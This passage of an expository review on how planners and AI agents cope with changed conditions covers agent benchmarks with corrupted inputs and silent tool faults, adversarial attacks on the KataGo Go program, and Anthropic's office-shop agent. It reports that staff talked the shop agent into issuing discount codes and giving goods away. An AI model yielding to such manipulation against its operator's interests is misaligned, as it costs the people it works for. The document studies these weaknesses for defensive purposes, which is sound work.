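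Planners trained by imitation can fail in new places because they have learned shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* cites research showing that some copy the driver's previous action, which usually predicts the next one well in the training data. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. The policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tended to overfit to the other drivers it met in training, and its developers combined it with PDM-Closed partly for that reason.

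### Stock policies trained on changing demand

A planner can also prepare for change by training on it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, Haines and Baisa (2026) simulated a product whose average daily demand switches between 5 and 25 units. Demand has a 3% chance of switching each day, so each level lasts about 33 days on average. The planner cannot directly observe which level applies.

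They compared two policies trained by reinforcement learning with a classical rule that orders up to a level $S$ whenever stock on hand plus stock on order falls to $s$ or below. One learned policy receives only the last five days of demand, while the other has a memory that carries information forward. They tuned $s$ and $S$ separately for each delivery time. The table shows the average total reward over 30 simulated runs of 5,000 days each. It also shows the chance, calculated from the 3% figure, that demand switches at least once during the delivery time.

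| Delivery time | Chance of a switch | Policy with memory | Policy without memory | Classical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0% | 1,738 | 1,724 | 1,625 |
| 3 days | 9% | 1,185 | 1,004 | 771 |
| 6 days | 17% | 777 | 431 | 137 |
| 10 days | 26% | 329 | 151 | −201 |

When deliveries are immediate, the classical rule earns almost as much as the learned policies, because it can correct a wrong order the next day. With a ten-day wait, the classical rule loses money. The policy with memory also loses four-fifths of its reward as the wait grows from zero to ten days, though some of that loss would occur even with stable demand. Knowing the current level of demand doesn't help when demand switches after the order is placed.

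The learned policies were trained on the same pattern of switching, with the same two levels and the same 3% chance, so the test measures how well they handle a familiar kind of change. It has no run with stable demand for comparison, and it doesn't include a jump to a third level, such as 50, that would be new to all the policies. Such a jump would be a closer parallel to the German streets in the driving test.

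The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it had to use a single pair of numbers for both levels of demand. Haines and Baisa acknowledge that the limit of 40 units per order constrains the classical rule more than the learned policies. For future work, they propose a fairer comparison with a rule that estimates the current level of demand and switches between two pairs of numbers. They also trained each policy only once per delivery time, and several policies were still improving when training stopped.

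The policy with memory had an advantage partly because it allowed more shortages. With a six-day delivery time, it met 84% of demand, the lowest share of the three policies, and held about half as much stock as the classical rule. That was the right tradeoff in the simulation, where each unit of unmet demand costs £1 and holding a unit costs £0.30 a day. A hospital would put a much higher cost on a shortage, so it would have to retrain the policy with that cost for the comparison to be useful.

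## How language-model agents cope with changed conditions

A learned stock policy needs retraining before it can account for a new cost. A language-model agent can often adjust after reading one sentence about the change, because it receives its instructions and most of its information about current conditions as text. But any of this text can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

### What goes into an agent's plan

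Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's purchasing agent to reorder gloves before the weekend. The agent's language model receives this request with the hospital's purchasing rules, notes from earlier conversations, and descriptions of the available tools and their inputs. The model writes an action, such as a call to the tool that looks up stock. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next action, which may continue the original plan or revise it. The cycle repeats until the agent places the order or stops without placing it.

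Each of these inputs can mislead the agent. The nurse may forget to give a glove size. The rules may name a supplier that the hospital dropped last year, and the notes may concern another ward. The stock tool may be described as counting boxes when it counts single gloves, or it may return last month's figure. The agent could often still place the right order by asking the nurse or checking one source against another, so a robustness test has to measure whether it does.

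### Altering one input at a time

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *AgentPerturb* by altering the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversations or the tool descriptions. For each of these four inputs, they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or introduced a mistake, which makes twelve kinds of change. When the change removed necessary information, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked.

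The tasks came from two benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks across several software applications, and gives credit only for completed tasks. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once with each of the twelve changes. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the models and the average for all ten.

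| Model | APEX-Agents, original | Altered | Loss | Toolathlon, original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 6% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 16% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 47% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 3% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28% |
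| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 41% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original APEX-Agents tasks and the largest relative loss on the altered ones. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored higher than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks.

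Many of the smaller differences could be chance. Each original score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, so one extra success raises a Toolathlon score by 4 points, about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol lost on that benchmark. Chance would typically move a score of 88 on 25 tasks by no more than 6 or 7 points, far less than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall of 41 points.

For the five models for which Xu and colleagues had a full breakdown, the most harmful change depended on the kind of work. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures did the most damage, and added clutter hurt more than missing or mistaken information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change.

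More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4% on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 47%, even though they are one point apart on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used. One version's result is also a poor guide to the next version's. GLM-5.2 lost less than GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents but much more on Toolathlon.

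One of the APEX-Agents tasks shows how a small gap can ruin an answer. The agent has to work out how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times annual earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns \$466 million, so the answer is

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Xu and colleagues deleted the number 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and did not ask the user for the missing number. It answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the purchase price.

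Xu and colleagues also read the reasoning from 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps. These runs were all failures by an unusually fragile model, so they don't show how often agents notice such problems and recover.

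The average losses do not predict what a company would see in practice, because the test includes each kind of change equally often, which is unlikely to be true anywhere else. One language model wrote the changes and another checked them. Both were instructed to limit mistakes to recoverable slips, such as a misspelt tool name, and not to alter numbers or dates, so the test omits errors like a wrong price. DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped to choose the changes and was also one of the models tested. All ten models ran inside the same agent software, and the 25 Toolathlon tasks were those, out of 79, that finished within the computing budget.

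### Rewording and visible faults

Removing information from a request makes a task harder for anyone, but rewording the request should make no difference. Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording and technical faults, using the capped ratio of success rates described earlier. They ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. In separate runs, tools failed with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out or returning an error.

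Most of the models scored close to 1 under the faults, and also when Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields or changed date formats. Rewording the requests produced much larger differences between models, and the newest ones showed only modest improvement. An engineer might expect the opposite, since "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, while a failed tool is a real obstacle.

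This is probably partly because these faults are easy to recognise and often temporary. After a timeout, for example, the agent may only need to call the tool again. Scores for rewording cannot exceed 1, so luck can lower a score but never raise it above that limit, and a score slightly below 1 is not evidence of fragility. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, even with identical wording. The study covers accidental faults but not attacks.

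### Why silent errors do more harm

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared visible tool faults with silent ones. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made one tool in each task fail in a fixed way, so that every model received the same fault. A visible fault returns an error message. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock, which the agent has to detect. Either kind can affect only the first call or last for the whole task. If a fault lasts and no other tool can do the job, the correct response is to stop.

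The table gives task completion rates, in percent, for three of the nine models. The first figure in each pair is the result with the standard instructions, and the second is the result with a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard instructions only) | 77 | 71 | 57 |
| Visible, first call only | 49 / 76 | 60 / 65 | 37 / 44 |
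| Visible, lasting | 27 / 40 | 30 / 43 | 23 / 25 |
| Silent, first call only | 6 / 28 | 7 / 43 | 10 / 9 |
| Silent, lasting | 6 / 25 | 9 / 34 | 7 / 9 |

A silent fault that affects only the first call is the easiest to repair, because calling the tool again returns the right answer. Yet without a warning, these models completed at most a tenth of such tasks. A model that reads an error message is likely to try again or use another tool, but a wrong value looks like any other observation, so the model bases later steps on it. If the hospital's stock tool reports 400 boxes of gloves when there are 4, the agent orders nothing, and no later step will reveal the mistake.

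Even rare silent errors matter in long tasks. If 1% of tool calls return a wrong value, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 18% chance of receiving at least one.

The warning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal and MiniMax-M2.7 hardly at all. Zhu and colleagues did not test it on tasks without faults, where it might lead agents to waste calls on needless checks or reject correct results. Even with the warning, agents recovered from about 28% of the silent faults that affected one call, compared with 81% of the visible ones.

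The low scores are only partly the agent's fault, because they combine errors it should have caught with errors that would be hard for anyone to catch. A negative stock count is obviously wrong, but the agent could detect a plausible wrong count only by checking a second source.

Silent failures were also the most harmful in a second, quite different benchmark, *PlanBench-XL*. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set 327 retail tasks and provided 1,665 tools, which the agent had to search as it worked. They replaced some of the tools it needed but always left at least one working route to the answer. A replacement could return an error message, return a useless value without warning, or do a similar but different job. When the same tools were replaced each time, the useless values led to the lowest accuracy for all four models tested.

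The agents also reused values from faulty tools. Under silent failures, the benchmark rejected an average of 12% of tool calls for containing such a value, compared with about 10% under the other two kinds of failure. This gap is small, so reuse may explain only part of the extra harm from silent failures.

The same study found a larger fall, caused by agents' trouble with long detours. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks without replacements, about 30% when one working route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest available. In failed runs without replacements, 78% of wrong turns came after the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward. Liu and colleagues also told agents to keep exploring whenever they gave a wrong answer. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the message revealed that the answer was wrong, which a real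 user might not know.

Errors in a tool's description can also go unnoticed. With one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a description cut the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one cut it by about 5. An agent soon finds out that a tool is missing, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error. Each group contained only about 20 changes, so the larger drop represents roughly four lost tasks and the smaller drop one.

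### Planning step by step

Correct observations seem to help agents cope with changed conditions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that either wrote a complete plan in advance or chose the next one to three actions after seeing the results so far. Adding up to ten irrelevant tools reduced GPT-5's share of correct complete plans from 77% to 55%, but its share of correct next steps only from 85% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's shares fell from 79% to 67% and from 87% to 86%, respectively.

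Feedback is only one possible reason for the difference. A complete plan also contains more choices, any of which could be wrong. A language model judged these plans and nobody carried them out, so the results concern planning alone.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game in which conditions change during play. The player must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby squares, sometimes wrongly, and has to discover some of the rules. The conditions change every 25 steps, the player jumps to another square every 50 steps, and its actions become less reliable after 100 steps.

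Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the smallest grid (6-by-6), won 50% of its games there and 38% on the 10-by-10 grid. GPT-5.2's win rate fell from 48% to 26%. The models' ranking changed with grid size, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions. But each model played only 50 games per size, so a win rate is typically off by about 7 points, and chance could explain much of the change in ranking.

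The main comparison has every disturbance switched on, so it can't separate the harm done by changing conditions from the difficulty of the game itself. The four stronger models won in 23 to 85 steps on average, so the change at step 100 came too late to affect most of their wins.

### When familiar names disappear

The tests so far damage information or change the world. A stricter test of dependence on wording changes only the names in a problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran such a test on 360 new planning tasks in eight areas, including moving blocks and delivering packages. They have updated the study with newer models since it first appeared in November 2025.

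Each task describes the objects, the starting position, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. The action "drive", for example, requires a truck in one city and a road connecting that city to another, and it moves the truck to the second city. Without using any tools, the model has to write a full list of actions that reaches the goal, and a program checks every step. In the scrambled version, random strings replace "drive", "truck" and all the other names. The rules stay the same, so every valid plan for the original task is still valid once its names are replaced in the same way. Classical planners, which search by applying the rules, are unaffected.

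| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-3.5 solved none. This is a large advance in planning, because some of the tasks need hundreds of steps. Every model that solved any tasks still did worse when the names were scrambled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning to solve 231 tasks in that form.

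Recognising familiar puzzles beneath the scrambling doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight areas, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban from its structure. But its total fell by 7 both in those areas, from 104 to 97, and in the other four, from 141 to 134. If it had been relying on memory, its total should have fallen much more in the areas it didn't recognise.

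These results apply to finding any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one, and that they typically solve tasks in seconds on a single processor, using a tiny fraction of the energy a language model uses. The task descriptions are also complete and correct. A model that can plan several hundred steps from an accurate description may still accept a wrong stock count, so these strong results do not contradict the poor ones on silent errors.

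### Training with noise

If agents do badly under faults because they learned in clean conditions, training them with faults should help. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Act under Noise*, using reinforcement learning to train two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on simulated service tasks. A language model played the user. Some simulated users were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details. Some tool calls returned errors, or results that were incomplete, misleading or padded with unnecessary text.

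For each task, the model made 64 attempts, of which at most half contained noise. Training began without noise. Whenever the success rate on noisy attempts came within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, Chen and colleagues made the noise more frequent and more severe.

On a separate noisy benchmark with six kinds of service work, training with noise raised the average success rate in every case, by between 1 and 7 points over the same training method without noise. It also raised success on clean tasks, by between 0.5 and 3 points. The protection against noise varied. On food-delivery tasks, the 8B model trained without noise dropped from 21.3% in clean conditions to 16.0% in noisy ones, while the noise-trained version dropped only from 22.3% to 21.5%. On retail tasks, the noise-trained 32B model still dropped from 60% to 43%.

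Too much noise during training hurt performance. When every training attempt contained noise, the 8B model's success rate on noisy delivery tasks was 13.3%, below the 16.0% it reached when trained without noise, and its score on clean tasks fell to 14.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled noise destabilises learning.

The gains carried over to tasks the models had not seen, but the experiments have not established that they extend to kinds of noise absent from training. The test noise came from the same two broad sources as the training noise, difficult users and faulty tool results, and the main experiments never withheld one kind of noise from training to test the models on it later. The improvement on clean tasks is weak evidence that the benefit is more general.

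It is unclear whether the trained 8B model learned to check tool results. Under noise, it made fewer tool calls per retail task than the untrained model (11.4 instead of 13.9) and wrote longer replies. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, and they may be right, but detecting a plausible wrong value usually takes an extra call to a second source. A direct test would train an agent with every kind of noise except misleading tool results, then measure whether it caught more wrong values than an agent trained without noise.

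## Random failure, common causes and deliberate attack

The faults in Chen and colleagues' training runs arose by chance. A plan that copes with such faults can still fail if several of its parts break for the same reason, or if someone chooses which part to break.

Suppose each of the hospital's five suppliers has a 5% chance, independently of the others, of taking payment and delivering nothing. The hospital can buy all 100 units from the cheapest supplier for 1,000, or 20 units from each of the five for 1,100. The table gives the chance of each shortage.

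| Units lost | All from one supplier | 20 from each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 20.4% |
| 40 | 0% | 2.1% |
| 60 or 80 | 0% | 0.1% |
| All 100 | 5% | 0.00003% |

Both plans lose 5 units on average. Spreading the order raises the chance of losing some of it from 5% to 22.6%, but cuts the chance of losing all of it to about one in 3 million. Whether that is worth the extra 100 depends on how much harm a small shortage does. If the hospital can borrow 20 units from a neighbour, spreading the order cuts the chance of an uncovered shortage from 5% to 2.3%. If it needs every unit, spreading the order makes a shortage more than four times as likely, unless the hospital also orders enough extra to cover the loss of one supplier.

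If an attacker stops one supplier, the first plan loses 100 units and the second loses 20. The two plans have the same average loss under random failure, but their losses under attack differ by a factor of five.

The difference depends on the attacker knowing which supplier has the order. An attacker who guesses has a one-in-five chance of taking 100 units from the single-supplier plan, so the average loss is again 20 units. But the hospital's optimiser always picks the supplier with the lowest price, so anyone who can see the price list can work out which supplier will get the order.

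### When five suppliers share one port

The benefit of spreading also depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose all five suppliers ship through a port that is closed for 2% of orders, and other problems bring each supplier's total failure rate to the same 5% as before. The spread order still loses 5 units on average, and its chance of losing any units falls to 16%. But its chance of losing all of them rises from one in 3 million to 2%.

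The suppliers' individual records look the same with or without the shared port, because each supplier fails on 5% of orders either way. The hospital therefore has to check how often they fail together. Two given suppliers would both fail on 0.25% of orders if they were independent, but on 2.1% if they share the port. This check needs a long history, because a hospital with records of 50 orders has a 36% chance of never having seen the port closed.

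Adding more suppliers that use the same port soon stops helping. If $n$ suppliers have equal shares of the order, each fails with probability $p$, and the failures of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the share lost is

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

In this example $\rho$ is about 0.39. The standard deviation of the loss is 22 units with one supplier and 16 with five, and it stays above 13.5 however many suppliers the hospital adds. Moving one of the five to a separate port would reduce the standard deviation about as much as adding a thousand suppliers at the original port.

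An attacker who can close the port removes 100 units from either plan, so a shared dependency is a good target as well as a source of accidental failures.

### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

A large plan may depend on thousands of prices, stock counts and travel times. The more inputs it has, the larger the gap between the effect of a random error and that of the worst error of the same size.

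The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, $s(x) = w^\top x$. Let a push $r$ of fixed length $\varepsilon$ change the inputs, which moves the score by $w^\top r$. The worst push points in the same direction as $w$ and moves the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. For a push in a random direction, the movement averages zero and has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\varepsilon \lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

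To see why, we can choose axes so that one lies along $w$. Only the push's component along that axis affects the score. The squares of all $d$ components add up to $\varepsilon^2$, and a random push is equally likely to point in any direction, so the square of the component along $w$ averages $\varepsilon^2/d$.

With 10,000 inputs, a typical random push moves the score only 1% as far as the worst push of the same length. Suppose an engineer tests such a plan with random pushes 20 times as long as the shortest one that would break it. Each push breaks the plan only if it lands at least five standard deviations out in the harmful direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the engineer might conclude that the plan tolerates errors of that size, although an attacker could break it with an error one-twentieth as large.

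Random tests expose a plan with no slack. If a constraint is binding, half of all random perturbations violate it, which is how Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found so many fragile plans in the NETLIB collection. Random tests are most misleading when a plan has enough margin to withstand random perturbations but not those chosen by an attacker.

A common cause can also produce the worst-case perturbation by accident. If the score is the sum of 10,000 costs, the worst-case perturbation raises every cost by the same amount. Independent errors almost never do this, but a rise in fuel prices might come close.

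The same factor applies approximately to many scores that are not weighted sums. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied programs that label pictures and proved that, if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, the random noise needed to change the label is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest change that would do so. For the larger pictures in their tests, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, gives the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights when the noise follows a bell curve, so the noise doesn't need to have a fixed length.

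Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst push only within $m$ randomly selected directions out of $d$. This attacker needs a push about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as one with full control. With 1% of the directions, the factor is 10. They checked the formula on four neural networks, averaging over 1,000 pictures for each, with $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$. The average push needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

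A further demonstration allowed only changes built from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network gave it a different label.

These experiments tested classifiers, and planners can behave differently. A small change in prices may move a linear program's solution from one corner of the feasible region to another, which breaks the assumption of a nearly flat boundary. The exact factor may then be wrong, but an engineer still can't infer the worst case from the average of many random trials.

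### Networks with hubs

Concentration can also make a deliberate attack more damaging than a random failure. Suppose a delivery company supplies 20 depots through one hub. If one of the 21 sites fails at random, the company loses about two depots on average, because the failure usually hits a single depot. An attacker would choose the hub and cut off all 20.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured this effect in two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most had few and a small number had very many. They then removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected.

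In the scale-free model, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average shortest path length between nodes unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the model with evenly spread links, the two kinds of removal had similar effects.

They ran the same test on a map of the internet and a sample of the web. The table gives the approximate share of nodes they had to remove before each network broke into small pieces.

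| Network | Random removal | Most connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Model with evenly spread links | 28% | 28% |
| Scale-free model | No sharp break | 18% |
| Internet map (6,209 nodes) | Holds together at high rates | 3% |
| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Holds together at high rates | 6.7% |

The scale-free model tolerates random failures better than the model with evenly distributed links, but it breaks sooner under attack. Random failures mostly hit nodes with few links, because most nodes have few. A long record of harmless failures is therefore poor evidence that a network would survive the loss of its hubs.

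An attacker would still have to identify and disable about 186 nodes to remove three per cent of the internet map. However, the study only counts connections. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, notes that robustness almost always has a dynamic side as well, which this kind of analysis leaves out. A real network could fail after fewer removals if traffic from a lost hub overloads the remaining routes.

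### How much can a real attacker do?

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argues that optimisation amplifies small errors. A flaw that affects a tiny share of cases hardly matters when cases arrive at random, but a process that searches for extreme cases will tend to find it. This can happen without an attacker, since a planner that searches a learned world model finds that model's errors in the same way. On this view, a system that faces strong optimisation needs evidence of reliability closer to a mathematical proof than to a good average record.

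Suppose a purchasing system mishandles one in every million possible orders. Ordinary customers who together place 1,000 orders a day would trigger the fault about once every three years. An attacker who can try 10 million orders on a copy of the system will almost certainly find one that it mishandles, and can then submit that order every day.

The main reply is that real attackers have limited access, knowledge and money. An attacker who can try only 1,000 orders has a 0.1% chance of finding that fault by trial and error. Fawzi and colleagues also argue that finding the worst-case change requires full knowledge of the model, which an attacker may not have. People constantly try to outwit one another too, and they mostly keep each other in check without deeply understanding how other people's minds work.

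The strength of this reply depends on how severely the attacker is limited. In the linear case with 10,000 inputs, an attacker who controls 1% of the directions can still move the score ten times as far as a typical random push of the same length. The comparison with people also assumes that attacker and defender have similar abilities, so it is less reassuring when the attacker is much more capable.

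### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

The best evidence on what a limited attacker can achieve comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, plans by searching a tree of possible moves, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. Its model of the rules is exact, so only its evaluation of moves and positions can be wrong.

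Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. When searching for a move, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

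Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games against a version that played without searching. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

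They repeated the attack against the protected version and got an adversary with a different strategy. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges a kind of position that seldom arises in normal play. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. As with the failed plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments, the predicted value gave no useful warning.

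More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games to the adversary. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% when it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference could be chance.

Wang and colleagues put the computing needed for the attack at 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single graphics processor. They estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, though a later estimate is 10%.

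Restricting access to a program would have given only partial protection. Without further training, the adversary won just 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. But once Wang and colleagues had used access and computing power to discover the weakness, a skilled person could exploit it without either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else.

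KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Several years of ordinary games were like a long series of random tests.

### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions like those in the attack. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network that searched only 32 positions per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

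Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this training on known attack positions, which the developers had continued and extended. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer instead of the type of neural network KataGo uses, in case that type caused the weakness.

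The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed against each defence. The computing share is the computing used to train an adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the computing used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's computing share | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
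| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The attack in the last row appears to need a lot of compute relative to the program it targets, mainly because Tseng and colleagues trained that new program only briefly. The extra training to adapt the old adversary still took less compute than training the program.

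Every defended program could still lose to some version of the ring attack. The versions differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and these differences matter little to a human defender. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. That trick accounts for the 91% win rate in the second row.

The defences worked well against attacks that the program had already faced. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the defenders completed only nine rounds. The arms race also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final defended one when both searched 4,096 positions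 per move.

They did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. The other adversaries in the table used roughly 1,900 to 7,300 GPU-days in total, which is much less than training KataGo took but beyond the reach of most hobbyists.

Go programs from several developers share the weakness, and switching to a vision transformer did not remove it, which suggests a common cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, the training method these programs share, because a program that learns by playing against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently. If they are right, checking one Go program's moves with another would give less protection than one might expect from programs built by separate developers.

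Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's work from the same year, which combined the two types of network. The combination was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other planners. Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be easy to make Go programs robust, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves and the main weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. This makes the failures worrying for planners in messier settings. But a Go program has to respond to every legal move, and the researchers could play as many practice games as their computers allowed. By contrast, a company can limit how often a stranger deals with its purchasing agent,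 refuse odd requests or ask a person to approve large orders.

### Manipulative customers in a real shop

The office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up had few such limits on its customers, who could message the agent as often as they liked. Anthropic reports that during the first phase, staff talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had quoted them. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

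The same agent resisted one familiar kind of manipulation, refusing requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in to friendly haggling. Testing only one of these would have been misleading. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant favours.

In the second phase, the chief-executive agent supervised the shopkeeper, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor issued three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It rejected more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

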